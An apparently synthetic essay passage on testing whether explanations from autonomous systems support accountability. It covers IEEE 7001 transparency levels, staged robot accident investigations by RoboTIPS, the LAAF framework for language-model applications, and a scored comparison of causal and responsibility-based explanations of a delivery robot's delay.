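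The examiner should test follow-up questions live, writing some of them after hearing the first answers. Buiten and colleagues consider dialogue especially useful for "why not?" questions, because these have many possible answers and the questioner may have to narrow them down. Wrong replies should lose more marks than replies that the records do not show the answer. Otherwise, a language model that always produced an answer would have an advantage over a system that reported gaps in its records.

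An examiner could test whether a forum can contest an account by inserting false statements and counting how many the forum catches using the evidence it would normally have. For example, the examiner might change the age of S1's map from two hours to 20. An operator who can check the time stamp should notice the error, but an injured person who receives only the text has to take the figure on trust. The examiner should also check whether the forum can question other witnesses and reject a defence, since catching an error is of little use if the forum can't act on it.

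The most direct test is whether people assign responsibility correctly in cases where the answer is known. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different explanations of the same incident, then ask who had which duty, whether that party fulfilled it, and whether any failure was justified or excused. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* had participants predict what a self-driving car would do, and rate their confidence, before and after receiving an explanation. Researchers could use the same method with judgments of responsibility to see whether an explanation corrected people's mistakes or only made them more certain.

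Omeiza and Kunze describe how Omeiza and colleagues built explanations of driving incidents from a tree of road rules, observations and the car's actions, then worked out by hand what the paths through the tree implied about accountability. A tree like this could serve as an answer key. In a related driving study, people who received contrastive explanations did best at the tasks in every type of event except near misses. They were also the only group whose positive comments about trust increased, so trust and performance can rise together. Researchers still have to measure both, because a rise in trust alone would not show that performance had improved.

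A fair answer key is difficult to write because experts may disagree about whether an excuse is good enough, even when the facts and duties of a case are stipulated. Researchers could use only questions on which several experts had independently agreed. They would also need cases in which nobody was at fault, so that people who always blamed someone would lose marks. Such cases matter because, as Lima and colleagues observed, people blame AI systems whether or not the systems explain themselves.

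### What IEEE 7001 tests

The engineers' association IEEE has a standard for assessing the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. It sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2021). The standard was published on 4 March 2022 and applies to software as well as physical machines (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* names five audiences: users, the broader public, certifiers, investigators, and expert advisers in litigation or administrative proceedings. The standard has five levels of transparency for each audience, because a user who wants to know what a care robot is doing and an investigator who wants to know why it hurt somebody need different information.

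*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard and adds a level 0 for no transparency. The table gives the paper's shortened requirements for robots. The paper does not set out the litigation levels in full, so the litigation column comes from its example of a hospital cleaning robot.

| Level | Accident investigators | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|
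| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Certified quality management |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions | An ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | Processes of ethical governance |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Complete audit trails for these processes |
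| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Not described |

For users, level 1 is a manual, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?"

An assessor checks whether the robot or its maker has the required feature. The result is fairly objective, and the standard can also make designers justify their choices. In the hospital example, the company aims for level 3 for investigators, so the log would contain the robot's decisions but not its reasons. The company justifies this by saying that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. An investigator who disagreed after an accident would at least know who had made that choice and why.

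A system can comply by reaching level 1 for just one audience, so a robot with only a good manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want companies to report the level it reaches for each audience.

S1 could reach level 4 for investigators if its log met the requirements of the lower levels and recorded its reasons, even if nobody had entered the mission's rule about new maps after aftershocks. An assessor would confirm that the log contained S1's reasons, but not check whether S1 had all the rules it should have had. The litigation levels cover more of what people did, but they concern a company's general procedures, and a company with excellent audit trails may still have failed to clean a particular camera.

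The standard also does not cover what happens after disclosure. An assessor does not test whether investigators reach the right conclusion, and a high level does not give an injured person the right to question anyone. The standard's drafters disagreed about whether a log was enough or the system should also explain it. They worried that an explanation would add an interpretation, which might be biased or wrong.

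The standard is also not specific to any industry. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no standard for explanations by driverless cars. Winfield and colleagues hoped that versions for particular fields would follow, and these might specify the rules and records that matter in each field.

### Staging accidents to test investigations

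Researchers can test whether records help investigators by staging an accident and having people investigate it. The British project RoboTIPS has done this with social robots, which work close to people. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) set out a plan for three staged accidents, using real robots and volunteers playing victims, witnesses and investigators. The project also developed Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box and proposed a common format for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

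In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) began with witnesses because the pandemic had delayed the live experiments. In November 2020, they interviewed 22 people individually over Zoom. Each participant played a 70-year-old living in a supported housing complex. A researcher told the story, showed illustrations and asked what the participant wanted to do.

The participant goes to collect a neighbour, Rose, for bingo and finds her on the floor. Rose's robot, which can detect falls, is nearby but has raised no alarm. It says it cannot connect to the internet. After an ambulance takes Rose away, the manager of the complex asks the participant to describe everything they saw and did.

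All the participants completed the task, and most noticed that some icons on the robot's screen were greyed out. But when they described the scene minutes later, several left out details, including what they had said to Rose and how they had called for help. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when the interviewer asked about it. These omissions show why investigators should check both witnesses' and robots' accounts against a recorder.

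The participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went home to fetch their own robot. The still pictures also made it hard to suggest that Rose's robot might have hit her, and only two people raised this possibility. Webb and colleagues were mainly testing the interview method, so the study does not show which kind of explanation would have helped the manager.

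*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a full investigation of a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in February 2024. Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and resumes work without waiting for another supervisor. The exoskeleton loses power, and a box hits him in the face.

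The project team had planned the power cut, so they knew the correct answer. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, arrived after the performance. They inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and a representative of the manufacturer, and then examined the recorder's data. The recorder was designed to store 12 values a second, including the position of the elbows and signals from the wearer's muscles, but a fault that day stopped it from capturing any muscle signals.

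The investigators correctly identified the loss of power with high confidence because every value in the log had dropped to zero. Without the muscle signals, they could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike, although the log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul.

The investigators also found that Paul had broken the company's safety rules by working without a supervisor. The recorder's measurements could not have shown this because they included neither the rule nor the manager's advice. The investigators recommended making such advice mandatory and adding a fail-safe to prevent the exoskeleton from freezing under load. The first recommendation concerns what people must do and the second concerns the manufacturer's design, although the investigation did not establish whether the manufacturer had breached a duty by omitting the fail-safe.

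The experiment's investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a visualisation tool, which IEEE's level 5 requires. They thought that reading the log before the interviews would have led to better questions, but warned that logs can mislead people because they record only part of what happened. A log full of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so the debriefing led to a proposal for a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is switched on and working.

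This is just one accident with two investigators, and the known answer covers only its cause. To test explanations, researchers would need to give several teams the same accident and evidence but different explanations of it, and agree beforehand on who had met which duties. RoboTIPS has shown that staging an accident is practical, and that is the hardest part to arrange.

### Frameworks for language-model applications

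The newest proposals concern applications built on language models, such as tools that answer doctors' questions or draft credit reports. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026 and combines their ideas into a framework with four layers: where the model and data come from, how the application works, how people oversee it, and how the organisation governs it and provides redress. Traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring apply to every layer.

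An example from Chaturvedi and colleagues shows how a framework could make a duty testable. A hospital compares the claims in a model's answer with medical guidelines and requires a support score of at least 0.85. If the guidelines support three of four claims, the score is 0.75, and a person reviews the answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a decision that someone must justify on the record. After a harmful answer, a forum could then ask who chose 0.85, why, and whether the review took place.

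Chaturvedi and colleagues present LAAF as a synthesis of existing evidence, and nobody has yet validated it. They found that researchers share no metrics for accountability and have argued for most mechanisms without measuring whether they work. Technical studies measure errors and bias, but governance studies don't measure oversight or redress. The framework's legal part also needs correcting because it gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, most of which the EU has postponed.

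The 20 questions that Nguyen and colleagues used to assess the agent OpenClaw are easier to apply, but they have not been validated either. Validating such a checklist would require showing that independent assessors get similar results on the same systems, and that those results predict whether a forum could hold someone to account after a real failure.

### Marking two explanations of the late delivery

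S1's delay can show how the tests work. A short causal explanation might read:

> S1 is several hours late. C3 was collecting casualties on the direct route, so S1 took a detour that added an hour. An obstacle missing from S1's two-hour-old map then blocked the detour until D8 cleared it. Without the obstacle, S1 would have been one hour late. If the minimum map age for requesting a mapping flight had been one hour instead of 24, S1 could have requested a flight, which would probably have found the obstacle.

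A responsibility-based explanation might read:

> S1 had to deliver supplies to zone X and is several hours late. Its excuse for most of the delay is that the map showed no obstacle. S1 also had to give way to casualty rescue, so it left the direct route, where C3 was carrying out a high-priority rescue. This justifies the first hour of the delay. S1 could request a mapping flight only if its mission had a priority above 5 and its map was at least a day old. The map was two hours old, so S1 made no request.

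To measure coverage, an examiner might list eight duties from Cranefield and Oren's story. S1 had to deliver the supplies, give way to rescue and follow the rule on mapping flights. C3 had to rescue casualties, the mapping drones had to chart the area, and D8 had to clear debris. The operator had to set the mission's priorities and rules, and override the machines in critical situations.

| Test | Causal explanation | Responsibility-based explanation |
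|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Good: logs can confirm the events, but not what a flight would have found | Good on events; logs cannot settle whether the excuse and justification are sound |
| Coverage | 1 of 8 duties: the rule on flights, mentioned only as a cause | 4 of 8 duties: S1's three and C3's rescue |
| Follow-up questions | Good basis for "what if?"; poor basis for "who had to?" | Good basis for what S1 had to do; poor basis for "what if?" |
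| Contestability | Partial: the operator can dispute the facts, but the explanation states no standard of conduct | Better: the operator can also dispute the rules and defences, but may not notice a missing duty |
| Correct judgement | Likely for S1 and C3 only if the reader already knows the priorities | Likely for S1 and C3; not for the mapping drones or the operator |

These marks are estimates based on a fictional case, and no experiment has compared the two texts. The last row is the least certain, because it depends on how people would respond.

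The causal explanation is more useful for preventing another delay because it shows that a lower age limit would have helped. The responsibility-based explanation shows that S1 followed the rule, but the operator has to work out that the rule was the problem. The words "excuse" and "justifies" may also make the operator too quick to accept S1's defence. S1 could leave those words out and report only the rule and its own actions, but then the operator would have to ask what its defence was.

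The better choice also depends on the forum. The operator, who set the priorities, would lose little by reading the causal version. A relative of one of the wounded might conclude from it that C3 carelessly blocked the road. The relative needs to know about the duties, but an explanation covering all eight would be much longer and might well score lower for satisfaction.

Neither explanation states how current the mapping drones' charts had to be. S1 may not have access to this information, so marking its account down for the omission would be unfair. An examiner should measure coverage across all the accounts the operator receives, including one from the mapping team.
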